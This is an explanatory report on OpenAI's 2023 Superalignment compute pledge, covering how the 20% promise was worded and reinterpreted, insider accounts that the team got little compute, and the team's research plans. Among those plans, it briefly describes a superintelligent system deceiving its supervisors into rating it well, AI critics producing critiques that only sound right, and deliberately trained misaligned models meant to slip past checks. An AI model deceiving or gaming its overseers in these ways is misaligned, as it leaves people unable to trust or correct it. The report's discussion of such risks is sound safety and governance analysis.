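# OpenAI's Superalignment Compute Pledge and What Its Collapse Shows About Safety Commitments

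## The Superalignment team, its pledge and how an AI lab divides its computing power

Superalignment was a research team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from July 2023 to May 2024. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over the next four years. Ten months later the team's two leaders, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. Half a dozen insiders told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI maintains that it has kept the promise. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in an August 2024 post, reported by NDTV, that it covered safety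 efforts "across the entire company". Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on what the promise covered and how the company used its computing power.

### Who wants the chips

AI companies call computing power "compute". It comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips they use to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months. In 2024 OpenAI owned hardly any such hardware and rented capacity in Microsoft's data centres, so its compute was both the set of machines available to it and an expense.

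ChatGPT uses some of that capacity every time it answers a question, and a popular new feature can take up a lot of it within days. Capability researchers, who work to make models more powerful, need chips to test which ideas are worth a full training run and then to train the models. Safety researchers need chips too, because their experiments also involve training models, running them and studying the results. A GPU can do any of these jobs, but only one at a time.

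Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on compute for serving users and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. These numbers come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. According to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, only about a tenth of the research and development money, roughly $500 million, paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. Safety research is presumably part of that remainder. If so, a safety team competes for compute more with the many other experiments, many of which might lead to a better product, than with one enormous training run.

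The published figures do not show safety's share separately. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI to state that percentage if it did not plan to honour its 20% pledge.

OpenAI's managers divide compute in a budget they reassess every quarter, according to Kahn's sources. Between budget meetings, researchers can apply for extra GPU time, known as "flex" compute, but the same sources say OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected the Superalignment team's applications. A four-year pledge therefore depended on about sixteen quarterly budgets, each subject to whatever shortage existed at the time.

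OpenAI was already short of GPUs when it pledged a fifth of its chips, so it knew what they were worth. Newsday's *Big Tech has a troubling stranglehold on artificial intelligence* recounts that Altman told US senators in May 2023, "We don't have enough GPUs," and said the company would love it if people used ChatGPT less. Around the same time, Altman said in a private meeting in London that the lack of GPUs was delaying OpenAI's short-term plans, according to a blog post by one participant. Fortune (2023) reported that the post later came down at OpenAI's request.

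The clearest description of how OpenAI settles such conflicts dates from after the team closed. When OpenAI's March 2025 image generator went viral, the company took "a bunch of compute from research" and gave it to users. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called this "sacrificing the future for the present" in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Brockman was talking about research in general, including capability research, which suggests that other research teams, as well as safety teams, lose chips when demand jumps. Growth has not obviously eased the problem. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate, and Brockman still expected demand to exceed supply.

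### What the team planned to do

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The method behind ChatGPT in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. They often could not do so for a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human. A July 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warned that a superintelligent system might deceive its human supervisors into rating it well. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had no solution to this problem and that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

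The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do alignment research at roughly human level, and have it solve the problem. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview recorded just after the announcement, Leike described the idea as replacing tasks rather than people. Some of those tasks, such as coding and running experiments, are ordinary machine learning, and Leike expected the wider field to automate them anyway. The team itself would automate the tasks specific to alignment, above all deciding which experiments are worth running. The plan depended on automating nearly all of the work. If machines do 99% of it, the same staff can in principle produce about a hundred times as much, and at 99.9% about a thousand times as much.

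Training such a system is difficult because experts disagree about what good alignment research looks like. Leike's answer started from the claim that judging research is easier than producing it, so one AI model can help people judge the output of another. This approach is known as scalable oversight. In the simplest version, one model writes some code, a second model writes a critique that points out a bug, and a person who would have missed the bug can confirm it. The person and the second model can then supervise a model together on harder tasks, and the process repeats. The team also wanted to study generalisation, which is whether a model that has learned from easy problems, where people can check the answers, also behaves as intended on problems where they can't.

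Leike also had a way to measure how good the critiques were. Researchers take a sound answer and plant a subtle flaw in it. They train one version of the model to tell the flawed answer from the original, ask another version to write a critique, and compare how often each catches the flaw. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems that its critiques leave out. Filan raised the harder worry that a critic trained on human approval may write critiques that only sound right, and that each further round could make this worse. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things the team had to find out, and thought it could do so by experiment.

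Validation followed training and meant checking the finished system with methods that had not been used to train it, so that it could not simply have learned to pass. The two methods OpenAI listed were an automated search for bad behaviour and automated interpretability, which uses AI to examine a model's internal workings. Leike's group had already tried a crude form of automated interpretability by having GPT-4 write a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Leike conceded that most of the explanations were poor.

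The last step was to test the team's methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods caught them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless aims, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, so that a model that slipped past every check would do no damage. The aim was to find out how much help a model needed before it could lie consistently enough to go undetected.

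If all this succeeded, the first automated researcher would work on aligning a somewhat more capable successor, which would then do the same for the next. Filan objected that a system creative enough to do this, and expert in how AI goes wrong, might itself be dangerous, in which case the hard part would come before any automated help was available. Leike called this an empirical question and argued that the researcher could work on small, self-contained tasks with no long-term goals of its own. He thought it mattered little if such restrictions made the researcher less capable, because it "doesn't have to compete in the market". His reply addresses competition between products but not competition for the chips the researcher would run on, where the market mattered a good deal.

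### Why the plan needed so much compute

Leike summed up the strategy as "turn compute into alignment". Each part of it could use more GPU time to get a better result. The team could generate many critiques and keep the best, explain more neurons in larger models, and eventually run many copies of the automated researcher. The human team would stay small. It had about 20 members in July 2023, and Leike thought it unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years, because the growth would come from "millions of virtual people". Most research groups can partly offset a shortage of chips by hiring more people, but this team had chosen to rely on chips instead.

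The 20% figure was a compromise with the rest of the company. Leike told Filan that it had to be large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but that people could reasonably doubt OpenAI would keep a much larger pledge, since the company still meant to train frontier models, the most capable of their day.

A low share of compute in the first year would have been consistent with the team's schedule. Leike hoped to know by about mid-2025 which techniques would work, to have the automated researcher mostly finished a year later, and to solve the main problem by mid-2027. GPT-4 was "just not very useful" for alignment research, and the team was still learning how to use its compute wisely, so its heaviest use would come in the later years. Refusing requests for compute that the team already knew how to use is harder to reconcile with that schedule.

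OpenAI was still pursuing automated research after the team was disbanded. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some people hope that such systems will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear what will happen once AI builds its own successors with little human involvement.

### From announcement to closure

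- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announces the team and the pledge.
- 14 November 2023: Altman halts new sign-ups for the paid version of ChatGPT. New features from the previous week have pushed usage beyond the company's capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023).
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who is back as chief executive five days later.
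- 14 December 2023: The team publishes its first research paper, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reports.
- 14 May 2024: Sutskever announces a departure from OpenAI, and Leike follows within hours with a two-word post, "I resigned". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, notes that OpenAI showed off a new flagship model, GPT-4o, the same week.
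- 17 May 2024: Leike, whose last day was the 16th according to a post in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, writes that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, relay a report the same day that OpenAI has dissolved the team. About 25 people remain on it, and they move to other groups. The company's explanation, in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), is that it began merging the work into its wider research "weeks ago".

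The November crisis began when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and Altman returned. Sutskever lost the board seat and, by Kahn's account, never came back to work before formally leaving in May. The team therefore spent its last six months without the more senior of its two leaders.

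### The question the case tests

AI companies make many safety promises that no law requires. The question here is whether such a promise can hold once keeping it means giving up something the company needs to compete. OpenAI's pledge is an unusually good case to examine because it was public, specified a figure and a time period, and concerned computing power, the resource the company was shortest of. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the pledge at the time as the biggest single commitment to AI safety research by any leading lab or government.

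"Pressure" in this context means rival labs, product launches and paying users who want the same chips. OpenAI was losing money and depended on investors such as Microsoft, so, as Hetzner observes, it had to constantly deliver results ahead of competitors like Google. Leike anticipated a version of this danger in the interview with Filan. He imagined a finished model that would earn a billion dollars a week (a figure picked for effect) while a few experts still doubted that it was safe, so that every week of caution cost another billion. Similar but less visible pressure could weaken the pledge even if nobody released anything dangerous, because someone only had to decide, for one more quarter, that other work needed the GPUs more.

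Within days of the team's closure, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) presented it as part of a race in which OpenAI and its competitors were building ever more capable systems as fast as they could. The dates also allow other explanations. Demand for ChatGPT outgrew OpenAI's capacity in the same week that Sutskever turned against Altman and lost, so if the team found it harder to get chips after November 2023, customer demand and company politics are both plausible causes.

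## What the promise said and how much computing power it covered

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its July 2023 announcement, in different terms. In the summary at the top, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same share of that compute "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment".

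Neither version gives a number of chips, a yearly schedule or a list of the work that counts toward the pledge. Readers had to work out who would get the compute, what it was 20% of, and when OpenAI had to provide it.

### Who would get the compute

"This effort" could mean the new team or the wider attempt to solve the problem, since OpenAI mentioned both in the same sentence. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI invited researchers to "join this effort", which sounds like the team, and hoped that "a focused, concerted effort" would solve the problem, which could include anyone. The longer version is clearer because it commits the compute to the problem. But OpenAI put that sentence under the heading "The new team", straight after describing the people it wanted to hire, so readers could easily take the 20% as the team's budget.

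Even well-informed people did so. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, introduced an interview with Leike that summer by saying that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to a project Leike would oversee. Wiblin later suggested that the new team might have about the most compute per person of any. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was better at scaling might then use a lot of the compute to run it. With Filan, Leike seemed to make the same correction in mid-sentence, saying that the 20% would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

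Leike said this in July 2023, long before anyone disputed whether OpenAI had kept its promise, so it is good evidence that the compute never belonged to a single team. But it doesn't show that the pledge covered every kind of safety work. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Leike likewise told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the ChatGPT product, while the new project took on "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

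It is less clear what counts towards the pledge when the team's methods are used in products. OpenAI's wording included scaling methods up to deployment, and Leike told Filan that if the team did its job well, its methods should help align GPT-5. If the team invented an AI critic and OpenAI used it to train a commercial model, the GPU time the critic used could arguably count, even though it also improved a product. Something similar had already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT. Leike said the practical side of the old alignment team's work had moved to other parts of OpenAI, where probably more than a hundred people were now doing it. If all of their compute counted, OpenAI might have been able to meet much of the pledge without changing anything.

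### A fifth of what

Leike told both interviewers that compute "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at that moment, plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. This total therefore included more than the machines running in July 2023, but it was fixed, so it excluded chips that OpenAI ordered in August 2023 or later.

Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep to roughly the same proportion as new capacity came in. Leike said that depended on how things went, since the team might need much less than the 20%, or might need a lot more and "have to go back and ask for more". Leike was optimistic about how such a request would go, and told Wiblin that "we've mostly won" if asking for more GPUs was all it took to solve the problem.

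One of Wiblin's listeners had already pointed out that OpenAI's compute was growing every year, so a fifth of the 2023 stock might become a small part of the total. The listener also raised the concern that OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, and said that by that measure it was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

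That is a fair answer to whether alignment research was about to get more resources than before. It is less reassuring if those resources need to grow with the models being studied, as some of Leike's plans required. Automated interpretability, for example, takes more computing power as the models grow.

People tended to leave out the words "to date" when they repeated the pledge. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could be read to include chips the company had yet to buy. OpenAI's own wording makes this mistake easy, since "over the next four years" comes right after "secured to date", and a hurried reader can take it to describe when the compute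 is secured instead of when it is dedicated.

### What 20% comes to when the total keeps growing

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

These options raise the question of whether OpenAI owed a fifth of its machines or a fifth of one year's computing. Researchers could use the machines for the full four years, which would give them four times as much computing in total as one year's amount spread over the same period. Leike's definition, with its purchase orders, sounds like a set of machines. But Leike also talked about spending the compute wisely and not squandering it, which sounds like a budget that runs out.

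Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and the total triples each year, so the company has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years of the pledge. A unit-year is one unit running for one year. The percentages below are shares of OpenAI's total computing power in each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
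| 20 units throughout | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 unit-years, spread evenly (5 a year) | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 unit-years, back-loaded (2, 2, 2, then 14) | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 |
| A fifth of the growing stock | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

OpenAI would have 4,000 unit-years of compute over the whole period. A fifth of the original machines would provide 2% of that, and a fifth of one year's computing would be 0.5%. Someone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute would have expected ten times as much as under the more generous literal reading and forty times as much as under the less generous one.

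The back-loaded schedule also helps OpenAI because nobody can show until the last year that the company has fallen behind. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. That would clearly breach a promise of "20% each year", but it is about what one would expect in the first year under the back-loaded reading.

Back-loading can also be justified, since the team expected to use the most compute late and would reasonably want OpenAI to hold some in reserve. But by then, a reserve fixed in 2023 would be a very small part of the company's compute.

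### OpenAI's actual growth

OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown faster than in this example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates it from the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that this capacity was equivalent to roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Power capacity tripled each year, but computing power grew about fourfold a year because newer chips do more with each watt.

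These estimates don't cover July 2023, but the end-of-2023 stock is a reasonable stand-in because the pledge also covered chips on order, some of which would have arrived by December. A fifth of that stock is 20,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had set that many aside and kept them there, they would have made up 20% of its stock at the end of 2023, 5% at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again in 2026, to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, which would reduce the share to 0.3%. The share should be lower still when the four years end in July 2027. If OpenAI owed only a fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly over the four years, the final share would be under 0.1%.

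The margins of error are wide but don't change the conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, so the 1.2% could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.6%. A separate estimate based on cloud spending is very close for 2025 but higher for 2024, which would lower that year's share from 5% to 4%. The size of the base is more uncertain, because OpenAI has never said how much computing power it had on order in July 2023. If those orders made the base twice as large as assumed here, every percentage would double, but the share in July 2027 would still be below 0.6%.

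Running 20,000 H100-equivalents for all of 2024 would have cost around $340 million, at the rate of about $1.95 an hour each that Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's rival Anthropic paid that year. This is 5% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024, but only about 0.7% of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's compute spending was still tripling each year in November 2026.

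Under the weaker reading, the longer OpenAI waited, the smaller the share of its computing power it would have to give up. If it had put nothing towards the pledge by the end of 2026, it could still deliver the full amount on time by then assigning 40,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.6% of its projected stock, to superintelligence alignment for six months. Providing the same amount of computing in the pledge's first year would have meant giving up a fifth of its machines during a shortage.

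### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". If it did, they wanted a description of the steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage.

The senators cited the announcement in a footnote, but they left "secured to date" out of their paraphrase, which made the promise much bigger. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety research, which made the promise easier to keep. They asked for a percentage only if OpenAI answered no, so it could answer yes without giving one.

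OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied at the end of July that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety, and that this "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". He added that OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment. Altman made the same point in a post on 1 August that began "as we said last july". NDTV, which covered both statements, described the promise simply as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources over multiple years.

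The wording had drifted a good deal in thirteen months:

| | 20% of what | For what | Over how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, summary | compute "secured to date" | "this effort" | not stated |
| Announcement, body | compute "secured to date" | superintelligence alignment | four years |
| Senators' question | OpenAI's computing resources | research on AI safety | not stated |
| Kwon's reply | resources it "had secured" | safety efforts across the company | "a multi-year period" |
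| Altman's post | "the computing resources" | safety efforts across the company | not stated |

In OpenAI's reply, written after the team had gone, Kwon said that the commitment had never been just for a specific team. The 2023 record supports him on this point. OpenAI said at the time that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin outright that the compute wasn't necessarily for the Superalignment team. Anyone who accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise to give that team 20% is relying on the looser summary, or on what most people understood the promise to be.

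The claim that the pledge covered safety in general is much weaker. In July 2023, OpenAI said the compute would go to superintelligence alignment, and it listed the safety of current models separately, as work it was already doing. The difference is large in practice. An AI company has to test its models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests and watch for abuse, if only because customers and regulators expect it. If OpenAI can count the compute for that work, it might reach a fifth of its 2023 stock without using any on controlling AI smarter than people.

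OpenAI was also slow to correct the popular reading. Kahn contacted the company in May 2024, before publishing a story whose main claim was that the team never got its 20%, and OpenAI did not respond. If it had always meant a company-wide pledge, this would have been an obvious time to say so. Its silence is weak evidence, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons, but OpenAI gave the company-wide explanation only after senators had asked in writing.

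The reading most favourable to OpenAI that still fits the 2023 text counts any team's work on superintelligence alignment. Even on that reading, it is unclear whether the promise was on track in 2024. The Superalignment team was the company's main bet in that area, and its members said it got very little compute. The promise could have been on track only if other teams were doing a lot of superintelligence alignment research or OpenAI was saving the compute for later. In his answer on the pledge, Kwon named no such teams and gave no schedule.

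### OpenAI's missing accounts

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any accounting of the pledge. An accounting would have to include at least how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects it counts toward the pledge, and how much GPU time those projects have used.

OpenAI does seem able to produce figures of this kind. For *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how far AI agents had sped up its own research, it analysed how it divided GPUs among classes of model for one type of training. In the week after OpenAI imposed tighter security rules on a model called Astra in August, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI also reported that most Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August, measured by GPU allocation, were meant to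 test safety and security improvements. If it can sort its GPU time by purpose over two and a half weeks, it could presumably do the same for alignment research over three years, but the report doesn't include that figure.

OpenAI also published a 20% figure in 2026 that is unrelated to the pledge. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the extra compute needed to monitor certain models as 20% of the inference compute being monitored. OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute that involves, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

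On the wording alone, OpenAI promised a fifth of a fixed 2023 stock of computing power to one research problem, not to the Superalignment team or to safety work in general. The texts leave unclear whether the company owed machines or a quantity of computing, how much it had to provide in any given year, and where alignment research ends and product work begins. Because the four years run until July 2027, OpenAI can still answer any complaint about a shortfall by saying that the rest is still to come.

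## What people inside OpenAI said happened

People who knew the Superalignment team's work say the team received very little of the computing power OpenAI pledged. Most of the public evidence comes from half a dozen unnamed insiders in Kahn's article, which Fortune published on 21 May 2024, four days after the team closed. All of them correctly compared the team's share with what OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, leaving out what it bought later.

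### Requests and refusals

Only about four of OpenAI's quarterly budgets covered the team, and Kahn's sources said those budgets gave it far less compute than the pledge implied. OpenAI also usually turned down the team's requests for flex compute between budgets.

Bob McGrew, then OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about these refusals. Others were involved in the decisions, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Kahn names nobody else and doesn't report whether Altman had a say. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

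If this is right, the people who turned down the team's requests were senior managers with responsibilities well beyond safety. That is normal when many teams share one pool of chips, but it means they had to consider all the other uses for the same GPUs when they considered a Superalignment request. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone involved was responsible for making sure OpenAI met the pledge.

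Kahn does not compare the Superalignment team's treatment with that of other teams. Any OpenAI researcher could ask for flex compute, and if the company was refusing most requests from everyone, the team may have fared no worse than the rest. Even so, it was the only team that OpenAI had publicly promised compute.

The pledge seems to have been little help to the team in these arguments. Without a clear way to calculate the 20%, the team couldn't show at the end of a quarter how many GPU hours it was owed. A manager could refuse a request without having to admit that this put OpenAI behind on its pledge, because nobody had defined what counted as behind.

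A source also said that the shortage delayed the team's more ambitious ideas, though it still published some research. Kahn doesn't describe those ideas, so it's hard for outsiders to judge how much compute the ideas needed or what they might have achieved.

### When the shortage began

The sources disagreed about the timing. Five told Kahn that the team had more trouble getting compute after the board crisis of November 2023. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute. According to some press reports, Sutskever was still helping to lead the team remotely that winter. Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving.

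One source disputed this version and said the compute problems had been there from the start.

Both accounts could be partly right, since a team that starts out short of chips can later get even fewer. They differ mainly on how much changed in November. The team was only four and a half months old by then, so its members could compare perhaps two budgets before the crisis with two after it, and one bad quarter could easily look like a trend. Someone who needed a lot of GPUs in August would also remember the autumn differently from someone whose project started in January.

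The timing matters for explaining the refusals, because a shortage that began in July can't have been punishment for a vote in November. The sources' disagreement about when the trouble started also makes them a little more believable on the main point, since they would probably have given the same date if they had coordinated their story.

### Anonymity and the exit agreements

Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both, so some of them presumably still worked at OpenAI.

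The fear about equity came from the separation agreement that OpenAI made departing employees sign. The agreement had a strict non-disparagement clause and let the company take back the vested equity of anyone who criticised it in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI also told employees that they would forfeit their equity if they refused to sign. After the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it was already changing its exit paperwork, and that former employees worried about what they had signed could contact him.

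These equity stakes could be very large. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI in 2017 and is now its chief futurist, testified in 2026 that he held more than $50 million in equity, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Few people on the Superalignment team probably had that much, but even a small fraction of it would be a lot to risk by commenting to a reporter.

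The threat applied only to criticism, so there were probably more critics than those who spoke to Kahn. Former employees who thought OpenAI had treated the team fairly could say so openly without losing anything, yet no member of the team appears to have said publicly that it got its share.

Kahn knew who these people were, but because they are unnamed, nobody else can check what jobs they held, whether they had seen the budgets themselves or what they thought of Altman. An unnamed source also risks little by exaggerating, and the team's members had reason to be angry that week because OpenAI had just closed the team.

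Team members knew how many GPUs they could use and how often OpenAI turned down their requests. They are less likely to have known OpenAI's total compute in July 2023, which included chips on order, or how much compute other groups were using for alignment research, so even a completely honest account could be wrong on those points. Uncertainty about the total hardly matters if the shortfall was as large as they described. If the team had 2% of the total its members believed OpenAI had, their estimate of that total would have to be ten times too high for the true share to reach 20%.

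The second gap is more serious. The pledge, as OpenAI wrote it, covered work on superintelligence alignment by any team. Accounts from people who saw only the Superalignment team's budget are therefore good evidence of what that team received, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

### Leike and Saunders

Two former employees made similar complaints under their own names. Leike was the first. In his posts of 17 May 2024, he accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. He wrote that over the previous few months "my team has been sailing against the wind", that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that its research was getting harder to do.

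Leike had led the team throughout and knew its budget firsthand. He also published the criticism while OpenAI's exit terms still threatened the equity of former employees who criticized the company. But the posts are milder than what Kahn's sources said. "Sometimes" is much weaker than "routinely", and in the passages on compute that Kahn quotes, Leike neither mentions the 20% nor accuses OpenAI of breaking a promise. This may have been caution, but it would also fit his view in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for the team. His phrase about the previous few months is consistent with the accounts of the five sources who thought things got worse after November, but it doesn't rule out an earlier shortage.

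The second was William Saunders, who resigned after three years on OpenAI's technical staff. On 17 September 2024, he told a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that the team no longer existed and that its leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

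A witness who knowingly misleads Congress can be prosecuted, so Saunders's statement carries more risk than a comment to a journalist. It is also less specific, because "resources" probably includes compute but could also cover staff or management attention, and he gave no figure and didn't mention the 20%. The sentence fits Leike better than Sutskever, who had stopped working with the team long before he resigned.

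Saunders told the senators he had left because he'd lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about highly capable AI on its own. He was there to argue for regulation, including mandatory outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers. An account of a safety team without resources supports that argument, though the team's difficulties may equally be among the reasons he came to believe it. He also made other detailed criticisms of the company, including that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

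He also attached an open letter that he and other current and former employees of AI companies had signed. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They asked companies not to enforce any agreement that barred criticism over risk, and not to punish critics through their vested equity. This suggests that Altman's promise to fix OpenAI's exit paperwork hadn't solved the whole problem. A confidentiality agreement can stop someone from disclosing a compute budget even if they are free to criticise the company in general terms. That may be why Leike and Saunders both complained about resources without giving numbers.

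### A figure of 1% to 2%

In April 2026, almost two years after the team closed, the New Yorker published the first public estimate of the team's actual share of compute, 1% to 2%. According to Tech Brew, the magazine also reported that this compute was on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

By Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chip stock at the end of 2023, that share was equivalent to 1,000 to 2,000 H100 chips, or 40 to 80 for each person on a team of 25. Many university researchers would be glad to have that much, and it helps explain how the team could still publish research. But it was at most a tenth of what most people thought OpenAI had promised the team.

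Tech Brew's short summary doesn't give the base for the percentage. It might be the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or the growing amount it had while the team was working. The choice of base makes some difference but not a decisive one. If OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, 2% of what it had in May 2024 would be between 3% and 4% of what it had at the end of 2023.

If the estimate counts chips, the team's share of computing power was smaller than estimated, because older GPUs do less work per second. If the estimate already accounts for the difference in speed, the older chips would still have been a handicap, since they usually have less memory and are less suitable for experiments on the largest models.

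It is unclear how far this figure confirms Kahn's report. Tech Brew mentions notes by Dario Amodei and memos by Sutskever as the basis of the New Yorker's investigation. Amodei, who now heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, left OpenAI in 2020, well before the team existed, and Sutskever had stopped working with the team by the end of November 2023. An estimate that covers the team's whole existence must therefore have come at least partly from other sources, most likely people who had worked with it. Some of them may also have spoken to Kahn.

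One of Kahn's sources suggested a back-loaded reading of the pledge in 2024, with an example that also began with 1% or 2%. The source was not saying what the team got, but someone making up an example might well start from the real number. The match could be a coincidence. It could also mean that team members had 1% to 2% in mind as early as 2024, which would make the two reports more consistent but less independent.

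### How many witnesses there are

Later publications make the evidence look more extensive than it is. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long collection of concerns about OpenAI that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled from legal complaints, press articles, social media posts and open letters. Nolan notes that much of it had already appeared in the media. The collection is useful to readers, but the reprinted claims are not additional evidence.

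The accounts come from at least about seven separate people on or around a team of 25. Kahn had about six sources, presumably not including Leike, since Kahn describes five of them as backing up Leike's account. Saunders and anyone who later spoke to the New Yorker may have been among those six, so they may not add to the total.

The seven had also worked together, so they weren't independent observers. Some probably learned of the refusals from colleagues rather than from McGrew. After months of talking to each other, they may also have come to see any delay as a sign that OpenAI didn't care. They could easily have been wrong about motives, but it is harder to see how all of them could have been wrong about whether they had a fifth of the company's chips or a very small fraction of it.

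Almost everyone who knows how OpenAI divided its compute has something to gain or lose from the answer. Most insiders who have criticised the company have interests of their own. Leike and Todor Markov, another former OpenAI researcher, both went on to work for Anthropic. Markov said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees", as Fortune (2025) reported. Murati and Sutskever both left to start AI companies. People who stayed at OpenAI, like Achiam, tend to have a lot of money tied up in its success, and so do some who left. Sutskever's stake is worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

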